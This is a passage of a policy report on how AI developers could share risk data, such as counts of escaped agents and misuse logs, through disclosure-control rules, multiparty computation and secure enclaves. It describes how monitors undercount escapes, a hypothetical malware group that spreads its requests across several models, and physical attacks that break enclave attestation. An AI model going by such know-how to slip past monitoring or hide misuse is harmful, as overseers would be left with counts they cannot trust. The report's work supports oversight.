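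The median is a bad choice for five developers. It hides A's count well, because A could have 400 escapes and the median would still be 7. But an industry account is largely meant to show when a developer has that many. The median of five numbers is also one developer's exact count, so the trust would be publishing C's figure.

Delaying publication helps hide information about an unreleased model, but publishing ranges is a better way to hide an embarrassing record. Statistical offices have considered publishing ranges in place of withheld figures, but according to *Magnitude tabular data* they haven't adopted the method, partly because they think most users prefer actual numbers. Ranges look more attractive for five AI developers, because the alternative may be no number at all.

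A rate is promising because B can't subtract its own escapes from it without knowing how many tests all the developers ran. The handbook treats ratios as usually safe for this reason, except when outsiders can closely estimate the denominator. Rivals might be able to closely estimate how many tests a developer ran if that developer had published hints about its computing budget.

The trust could combine these remedies, for example by publishing a range promptly, giving officials the exact total, and publishing that total two years later.

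The trust could also ask A for permission to publish the total. Under the p-percent rule, a contributor can waive its protection, and the trust then checks only whether the total exposes anyone else. If A agrees, B becomes the developer most at risk, but A can conclude only that B had at most 23 escapes, nearly twice its true count. The total of 63 now passes even at p = 30, and readers get the exact figure. A might agree if it already publishes its incidents, or if refusing would look worse.

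The rule for foreign trade statistics goes further and protects only companies that have asked for protection. The trust could adopt that rule for escape counts, but it would have to keep the requests secret, because a request would suggest that a developer had something to hide.

### What a total means

A total can mislead even if it exposes no developer. Suppose developer A counts every agent that escapes, while the others count every test in which at least one agent escapes. A's 40 escapes happened in 5 tests. If A counted tests too, it would report 5, the industry total would fall from 63 to 28, and A would drop from first place to third.

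If A switched to the common definition, the published total would fall from 63 to 28, although no developer had become safer. The total would also be easier to publish, because B would now be the largest contributor, with 12, and C the second largest, with 7. By subtracting its own 7 from the total, C could conclude only that B had at most 21, which is 75% too high. Agreeing on definitions might therefore protect A's secrecy better than adding noise would, and it would make the total more useful.

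Common definitions don't correct for differences in monitoring. If A's monitors catch 80% of its escaped agents and B's catch 20%, A's 40 reports represent about 50 escapes and B's 12 represent about 60. A careless developer can therefore report fewer escapes than a careful one because it detects a smaller share of them. The total would also rise if B bought better monitors, which readers might take as bad news. The trust could publish an estimate of the share of escapes each year's monitoring would have caught, but it would need to test the monitors to make one.

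Several developers may also report the same event. Suppose an agent at A breaks into a server that B runs, and both companies report it. If this happened 8 times, the 63 reports cover only 55 separate incidents.

Removing duplicates also makes A's count slightly harder to estimate. B no longer knows which of its 12 reports A also made, so the upper limit it can put on A's count rises from 51 to 55. But the trust has to match the underlying reports before it removes the names, so a developer can't protect itself by sending the trust only a number.

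## Can developers compute a joint result without revealing their inputs?

A data trust that publishes only safe totals still holds every developer's figures, and someone could steal or leak them. With secure multiparty computation, the developers could compute the total together without revealing their figures to anyone.

### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Suppose developers A, B and C had 40, 12 and 7 agent escapes last quarter and want to know only the total. In additive secret sharing, each developer splits its count into random pieces called shares and sends each share to a different server. Each developer's shares add up to its count modulo 100, meaning that everyone keeps only the last two digits of a sum, so 140 becomes 40.

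To split its count of 40, A picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 45 and 81. They add up to 126, which becomes 26 after dropping the hundreds digit, so the third share must be 14 to bring the total to 40. B and C split their counts in the same way.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum | Modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 45 | 81 | 14 | 140 | 40 |
| B's shares | 60 | 19 | 33 | 112 | 12 |
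| C's shares | 33 | 52 | 22 | 107 | 7 |
| Server's sum, modulo 100 | 38 | 52 | 69 | 159 | 59 |

Each server adds the three shares it received and publishes the result. Anyone can then add 38, 52 and 69 to get 159, which becomes 59, the true total. The method works because the servers add the same nine numbers the developers would have added, but by column instead of by row.

Server 1 sees 45, 60 and 33. It can't infer A's count from the 45, because A picked that number at random. Server 3 can't infer the count from its 14 either. A calculated that share from the count and two random numbers that server 3 hasn't seen, so every number from 0 to 99 was equally likely. If servers 1 and 2 combine what they have, they learn only that two of A's shares come to 26. Without the third share, A's count could still be any number from 0 to 99.

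The modulus has to be larger than any total the developers might reach, or 159 escapes would also come out as 59. In practice they would use a modulus much larger than 100.

*N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) gives the general definition of security, which is that each party learns nothing beyond its own input and output. Cryptographers test this by asking whether a party, using only its own input and output, could have produced convincing imitations of all the messages it received. If so, it learned nothing more from the real messages.

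### Who has to be trusted

With three servers, any two operators who combine their data still can't work out a developer's count, but all three together can recover every count. The developers should therefore choose operators that are unlikely to collude, such as METR, a university and a government agency. A thief would have to break into all three servers to get the counts, and a newspaper that requested the agency's records would get random numbers.

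If one server loses its shares or its operator refuses to publish its sum, nobody gets the total. Other forms of secret sharing let any two of the three servers produce the result, but then the operators of any two can also collude to recover the counts.

The simple version also assumes that the servers follow the protocol. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages, and malicious if it might break the protocol in any way. If server 2 published 62 instead of 52, the total would be 69 and nobody would notice. Stronger protocols attach to each share a check value that a server can't forge without a secret key, and stop if a check fails. They need more computing, but that hardly matters for a few sums.

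### What the total still reveals

If B and C tell each other their counts, they can subtract 12 and 7 from the total of 59 and learn that A had 40. No protocol that reveals the total can prevent this.

The developers therefore still need the precautions that statistical offices take, but can build these into the computation. The servers could, for example, apply the p-percent rule to the hidden counts. With *p* at 20, they would withhold this total, because C's 7 escapes are less than 20% of A's 40. Before anyone saw the total, the servers could also add the random noise that differential privacy requires.

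### Banks, hacked companies and employers

Finance has long had a similar conflict between secrecy and shared risk. Before 2010, even AIG and Lehman Brothers didn't have to report their borrowing or their exposure to other firms to any regulator. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) describes a way for banks to add up such figures without separate servers. Each pair of banks privately exchanges random numbers. Each bank then adds the random numbers it received to its own figure, subtracts those it gave out, and publishes the result. When the banks add up the published results, the random numbers cancel and only the true total is left.

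The researchers demonstrated this with the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The method gave the correct totals, but the loan figures were already public, so the demonstration doesn't show that banks would contribute secret ones. The proofs also assume that the banks neither collude nor cheat.

Abbe and colleagues suggest computing concentration indexes too, which show how much of a total comes from a few companies. An analyst would want one for agent escapes, because 59 escapes mostly at one developer call for a different response from 59 spread evenly. The usual index divides the sum of the squared counts by the square of the total:

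(40² + 12² + 7²) / 59² = 1,793 / 3,481 ≈ 0.52.

Publishing this index alongside the total would let B work out A's count. B knows that the other two counts add up to 47, and the only pair of whole numbers that also gives an index of 0.52 is 40 and 7. B could easily guess which was A's. Each result may look harmless on its own, so the developers have to check what all the results they plan to publish would reveal in combination.

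*SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presents a platform that MIT researchers used to compute joint results from companies' real secrets. It relies on homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Companies send encrypted records of cyberattacks to a central server, which adds them up without being able to read them. No one can see the result until every company has used its own secret key.

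Several large companies contributed details of their defences and of their losses from cyberattacks over two years. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports seven companies and 50 incidents, though a later paper by some of the same researchers says six companies. Three kinds of failure had each cost more than $1 million in total: not stopping malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised network ports, and managing logs badly. Every company had said that it blocked those ports. Either some of the blocks had gaps or some companies overstated their defences, and the combined figures can't show which.

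*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes SCRAM as a relatively simple prototype. It could only count and add, staff had to enter data by hand on isolated computers, and one company used the wrong format. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that many other companies were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing.

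In a later round, described in *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues collected data from 25 firms in one industry. The firms reported only four incidents above $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023, with losses of $580,000. Participants had expected much larger losses, and several suspected that mainly well-defended firms had joined. Some firms may also have left incidents out, but the researchers couldn't inspect individual records to check.

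That round also shows that pooling data from many firms can fail to hide one firm's losses. Only three of the 25 firms had losses to report, and the platform returned the number of losses in each size band as well as the total. By subtracting the likely losses of the other two firms from the total, the researchers estimated that the worst-hit firm had lost about $480,000. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, showed more generally that the platform's combined results reveal sensitive information about individual participants. Frontier developers would have the same problem with rare events such as serious escapes, which only one or two of them may have in a given quarter.

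Employers in Greater Boston have used multiparty computation to measure the pay gap between men and women. They submit encrypted payroll data, and according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council, nobody has to reveal private information for the analysis (*Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*). An early report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned (Brown, *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*). In 2023 the council reported that the gap had narrowed from 30 cents to 21, the first progress it had measured since it started reporting in 2016 (Wojtanik, 2023, *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*).

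The Boston pay project is the best evidence that organisations will repeatedly contribute data they wouldn't show each other. But its task was easier than counting escapes, because employers already keep payroll records and broadly agree on what a salary is. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes how the state has since adopted the method for pay data that employers must submit by law. A law could similarly require AI developers to take part in a computation without making them hand over their records to an agency.

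### Has anyone tried it with AI developers?

AI developers do not appear to have published a trial of multiparty computation on their risk data. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still prioritizes future work on ways to share incidents without exposing proprietary information.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the closest published trial. Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, rehearsed an evaluation in which neither the model nor the test data would have to be revealed, though both were public in this trial. The trial used a secure enclave instead of multiparty computation, and it involved one developer and a government body rather than several rivals.

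Records of banned accounts would be a good place for developers to start. Private set intersection lets several parties compare lists and learn only which entries they have in common, or how many. Four developers could use it to find an email address that two of them had banned, without revealing the rest of their lists. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) cites research on practical versions for more than two parties.

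The method finds only exact matches, so it would miss a criminal who used a different address on each service. A dishonest developer could also list addresses it had never banned. If B listed the addresses of people it thought were A's customers, it would learn from each match that A had banned that address. Limiting the length of each list would make such guessing harder.

### What cryptography can't check

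Suppose C types 700 instead of 7. The inputs then add up to 752, but the servers compute the sum modulo 100 and announce 52, which looks normal. A clerk at a data trust would have noticed the 700. With a larger modulus, the total would look odd, but nobody would know whose number to question.

A range proof can catch this kind of mistake. C first publishes a commitment, which hides its number but prevents C from changing it afterwards. C then proves mathematically that the number lies between, say, 0 and 100, without revealing it. Efficient range proofs have existed since at least 2000, when Fabrice Boudot published a method that *Investcoin* (2017) cites. But if C had 7 escapes and reports 3, the proof will still succeed, because 3 is within the range.

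Someone has to look at the logs to catch a false number within the range. An auditor could visit A, count its escapes and digitally sign the result. The joint computation would then accept A's input only if it carried a valid signature. The automotive survey also cites research on computing with authenticated inputs like these. The signature should cover the period and the definition of an escape, or A could reuse a lower figure from last year. Each developer could have a different auditor, so that no auditor saw everyone's counts.

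An auditor can't certify incidents that a developer's monitors never recorded. Audits also expose some of the information that the cryptography protects, though each auditor would see at most one developer's figures.

Abbe and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to lie about figures that nobody will see, and that a lie could badly damage their reputation. The argument is less convincing for AI developers, because a low industry total could help all of them avoid regulation and a false input is hard to trace to the company that supplied it. Abbe and colleagues accept that regulators would still need random inspections and penalties.

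Encryption also makes it harder to notice that developers are counting different things, because no analyst sees their entries side by side. Before the first computation, the developers could each classify the same 20 invented incidents and compare their answers openly. They would learn whether their definitions differed without revealing anything about real incidents.

### Is it an information exchange?

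No court or competition authority appears to have decided whether computing a joint result without revealing the inputs counts as an information exchange under antitrust law. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Secure Multi-Party Computation* calls for legal clarity, but the supervisor deals with personal data, not competition.

Developers could argue that they exchange nothing, because the servers receive random-looking numbers and no rival sees A's count. The consultant who combined the salaries in *Todd* had more access than these servers do. The developers could also show an authority the exact program they planned to run. Their engineers would not need to talk to each other, so they could not accidentally reveal a release date in conversation.

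A plaintiff would reply that the developers still agreed to produce a result and to let each other use it. Suppose four developers compute only how many of their unreleased models solve more than 30 of the 40 hacking tasks, and the answer is one. Developer A knows that its own model, Heron, is the one, so no rival's unreleased model has reached that level. The computation doesn't reveal anyone else's score to A, but A learns that it can safely delay Heron.

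The plaintiff has the better argument about the result. RealPage's customers didn't see their rivals' rents either, and the Justice Department still sued over the recommendations. A court would probably judge the output much as if a trustee had calculated it from readable data. Encryption would still help the developers by ruling out the claim that they used the exchange to read each other's records.

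| Joint result | How a developer might use it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that two or more developers have banned | To investigate who is behind them | Low, if each developer decides alone whom to block |
| Total escapes last quarter | To judge its own record | Low |
| Unreleased models that solve more than 30 hacking tasks | To delay its own model if no rival is close | Uncertain, and higher if repeated every month |
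| Average spending on containment | To cut its own spending if it is above average | High, because it is cost information |

Signed audit results could make a harmful exchange worse, as the audits at Agri Stats did. They would make a count of escapes more useful to analysts, but would make the average containment budget a better guide for developers that wanted to spend less.

Developers should keep a copy of the program and every result it produced. If a subscriber sued, a judge couldn't tell from the random shares on the servers what the developers had learned from each other.

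## Can secure enclaves let outsiders analyse data they cannot copy?

Multiparty computation is good at adding up counts and comparing lists, but some questions require analysis of the text of the records. A secure enclave can run an ordinary program on that text while hiding it from the analyst, the other developers and, in principle, the company that operates the computer.

### How an enclave works

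Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can create enclaves, and some of Nvidia's AI chips can work with them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations can share one. It takes six steps:

1. The processor sets aside part of the computer's memory and stops other software, including the operator's, from reading it. The operating system inside has no screen, keyboard or remote login.
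2. The processor encrypts everything in that memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops.
3. Each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. The resulting list of hashes is called a measurement. If someone changes one line of the analyst's program, the measurement changes too.
4. The processor signs the measurement with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so a developer in another country can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. This signed proof is called remote attestation.
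5. Each developer compares the measurement with the one it expects, which it can calculate by building the same software from public source code. If the two match, the developer sends the key to its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The program runs, the enclave releases the output that everyone approved, and then it shuts down.

Nobody outside Intel or AMD can do the check in step 5 for the lowest layer of software, because the chip makers keep its source code secret.

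### One question for three developers

Suppose an analyst at METR suspects that a group is building malware to attack hospitals by asking several AI models for small, innocent-looking pieces of it. At developer A, a user repeatedly said the code was for a dental clinic's backup tool. The analyst wants to know whether developers B and C have seen the same story. Comparing lists of banned email addresses wouldn't help, because the group uses new addresses each time. It also changes the wording, claiming to work for an orthodontist at B and writing in Portuguese at C.

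Each developer gives the analyst a few hundred invented conversations in the same format as its real logs. The analyst uses them to write a program in which a small, publicly available language model reads each conversation and rates how closely it resembles the dental story. All three developers read the code and agree on what may leave the enclave. The analyst will learn how many developers have at least five matching accounts, and the month of the first match. Each developer will receive a list of its own matching accounts.

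METR then rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The developers check the measurement and send the keys to their logs. The program reads three million conversations overnight, and the analyst then learns that two developers have matches, the earliest of them from May. A receives a list of 14 accounts and C a list of 9. B's list is empty, so B can work out that the other two have the matches. An enclave can't prevent such inferences from an approved result.

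The agreed format is important because a free-form summary might include a customer's name, so a person would have to check every summary before its release. The developers should also limit how often the analyst can rerun the program with a different pattern, since a thousand yes-or-no answers could reveal a lot about the logs.

A and C can check the matches by reading their own accounts. Missed cases are harder to notice, because nobody sees all the logs. Each developer could plant ten invented conversations containing the dental story among its real ones. If the program found only 19 of the 30, it would probably be missing more than a third of the real cases too. But neither the enclave nor multiparty computation would reveal whether C had left its worst month out of the logs.

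### What enclaves do better

Multiparty computation would be far too slow for this query. Servers that hold secret shares generally have to exchange messages to multiply hidden numbers, and even a small language model does many millions of multiplications for every word. An enclave does the same work at almost normal speed. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that the protection slows computing by less than 5%, but they don't report measuring it themselves.

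Enclaves can also run evaluations on a model's weights. An evaluator could put 40 secret hacking tasks into an enclave, and A could put in its unreleased model, Heron. A's engineers would never see the tasks, so they couldn't train Heron to pass them, and the evaluator would never hold a copy of Heron. If the evaluator ran the same tasks on other developers' models, the scores would be easier to compare than the developers' own results, although antitrust law would still limit who could see them.

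### What the developers have to trust

An enclave's guarantees depend on the chip maker. If Intel lost control of the keys it uses to certify its processors, anyone who had them could make an ordinary computer look like an enclave.

The developers also have to trust the approved code, because attestation proves which program is running but not that it is safe. If the analyst's program wrote account names into its error messages, and the developers missed this when they read the code, the measurement would still match and the names would get out.

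Even a genuine measurement may come from a different machine than the one the user is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a way to divert a connection to a compromised computer after the user had verified a legitimate one. The team tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected several products, including a system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

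Finally, someone could tamper with the hardware. Researchers published at least three such physical attacks in 2025. Two, WireTap and Battering RAM, compromised data that older Intel server chips were protecting, including the keys used for attestation. Intel replied that its memory encryption was not designed to stop such attacks. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped discover Battering RAM, warned that a data centre's maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace.

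The third attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer chips. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false proofs. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation while running programs without protection, and they extracted secret keys from a protected AMD system. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

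In September 2026 another team, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, disclosed an attack in *DDRop* (2026). It let them interfere with protected systems on both Intel and AMD chips, and forge attestation on Intel's. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device cost under $200 and that the attack gave full control of Intel's protected systems but had a more limited effect on AMD's. A simple software update can't fix the problem. Both companies acknowledged the findings and again said that attacks requiring physical access were outside their threat models.

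The chipmakers' position is consistent, since they never promised complete protection against someone who can open the machine. AMD has occasionally done more than it promised. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope.

Operators can sometimes break into an enclave without opening the machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that let someone with control of the host computer run code inside an AMD enclave. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which according to Tom's Hardware gave a malicious host full access to an AMD enclave's memory and let it forge attestation reports. AMD issued updates for both flaws. A developer can refuse to send its data to a machine that lacks the updates,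 but it has no similar way to reject a machine that has been physically tampered with.

### When a rival runs the machine

These attacks matter more for pooling than for most uses of enclaves, because the operator may compete with the developers whose data is pooled. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest cloud services, and all three belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to break an enclave's guarantees. TEE.fail and DDRop weaken this argument, because an operator with physical access to the machine may not need the chip maker's help. Suppose B runs the data centre, and the enclave holds A's misuse logs. An employee of B could tamper with the machine before A sent its key, and A would still see a valid signature and a matching measurement. Chuang and colleagues therefore advise users to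 make sure they trust their cloud provider, but many people use enclaves to avoid having to.

B might still be unlikely to try it. A company that sells cloud services would lose customers if anyone found out. Developers already trust rivals with valuable data, as Anthropic does when it runs its models on Google's and Amazon's clouds. B's temptation also depends on what is in the enclave. It would gain little from a list of accounts that A has banned, but Heron's weights might be worth a great deal to it.

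Contributors could use a machine that none of them runs. A university or a government laboratory could host it, but might not guard its server room as well as Google does. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded places, such as cloud providers' data centres, resist physical attacks better, and proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines. Chuang and colleagues similarly suggest that users approve individual processors known to be in secure places. AI developers might sensibly keep the machine in a locked cage at an independent data centre, whose staff could open the cage only with an observer from METR or another outside body present. The developers would register the machine's processor and refuse to send keys to any other.

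This makes an enclave more like a data trust, because the developers again depend on people and locked doors. But the cage's guards have no routine access to the logs, so a dishonest guard would need to tamper with the hardware, whereas a dishonest employee of a data trust might only need to copy a file.

### What the trials have shown

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined held their rehearsal with public material in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that they replaced Anthropic's model with GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute's test with five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that went on transferring the material, running the test and returning the result. At that pace, an analyst with 20 questions a week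 would keep staff at every developer busy for more than nine hours. The developers could save time by approving one program in advance and reviewing only the pattern it searches for.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced two trials using material that was actually secret. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, though "frontier-class" is generous for a model of that size and age. AVERI, a non-profit that works on evaluating AI systems, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's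 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

Trask and colleagues, who include staff of the participating organisations, report as their main finding that the method worked on real secrets. They don't report how Gemini scored. Much of the work was still manual. AVERI's staff judged the model's answers themselves, and the researchers consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing speed.

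The security was also less complete than the method is meant to provide. Hidden code is supposed to use only functions that can't send data out of the enclave, but Gemini depended on proprietary functions that AVERI couldn't inspect. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't reproduce each build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

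Google therefore owned the model, ran the machine and helped to verify it. The trial still protected AVERI well against its prompts accidentally entering Google's training data, which is probably the more common danger. It would have protected AVERI much less if Google had been determined to read the prompts, though nothing suggests that Google tried.

Each of these trials paired one developer's model with one evaluator's test, and none combined data from rival developers. A joint search of misuse logs would be simpler in one way, because the developers would contribute data rather than secret code, so everyone could read the whole program. But three or four competitors would have to approve it, and each might be curious about the others' logs.

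The US government may eventually help. NIST is working with OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI without exposing sensitive data. It plans to use the results for voluntary standards but has not yet reported findings.

Developers are already familiar with the technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models inside enclaves and a design from Anthropic for keeping users' prompts private. Companies that publicly rely on enclave protection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, received warnings from researchers about *TDXRay* (2026), a software attack on Intel's enclaves. All five could probably supply engineers for a joint trial.

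An enclave would suit a search through misuse logs, while multiparty computation would be safer for a simple count. Investigating a serious escape would still require people who can read the records and question the developer.

| | Secure enclave | Secure multiparty computation | Human-run data trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little extra computing, but a lot of legal work and code review | Low for sums, very high for analysing text | Permanent staff, offices and security |
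| Flexibility | Almost any program that everyone approves beforehand | Mainly counts, sums and comparisons of lists | Highest, because staff can follow up on what they find |
| What developers must trust | The chip maker, the approved code and whoever can open the machine | That the server operators won't collude, and that the program is correct | The staff, their security and the rules that bind them |
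| Readiness | Trials with one developer at a time, in 2024 and 2026 | In use for payroll data and tried on cyberattack losses, but not on AI risk data | METR's pilot with four developers, and long experience in aviation |
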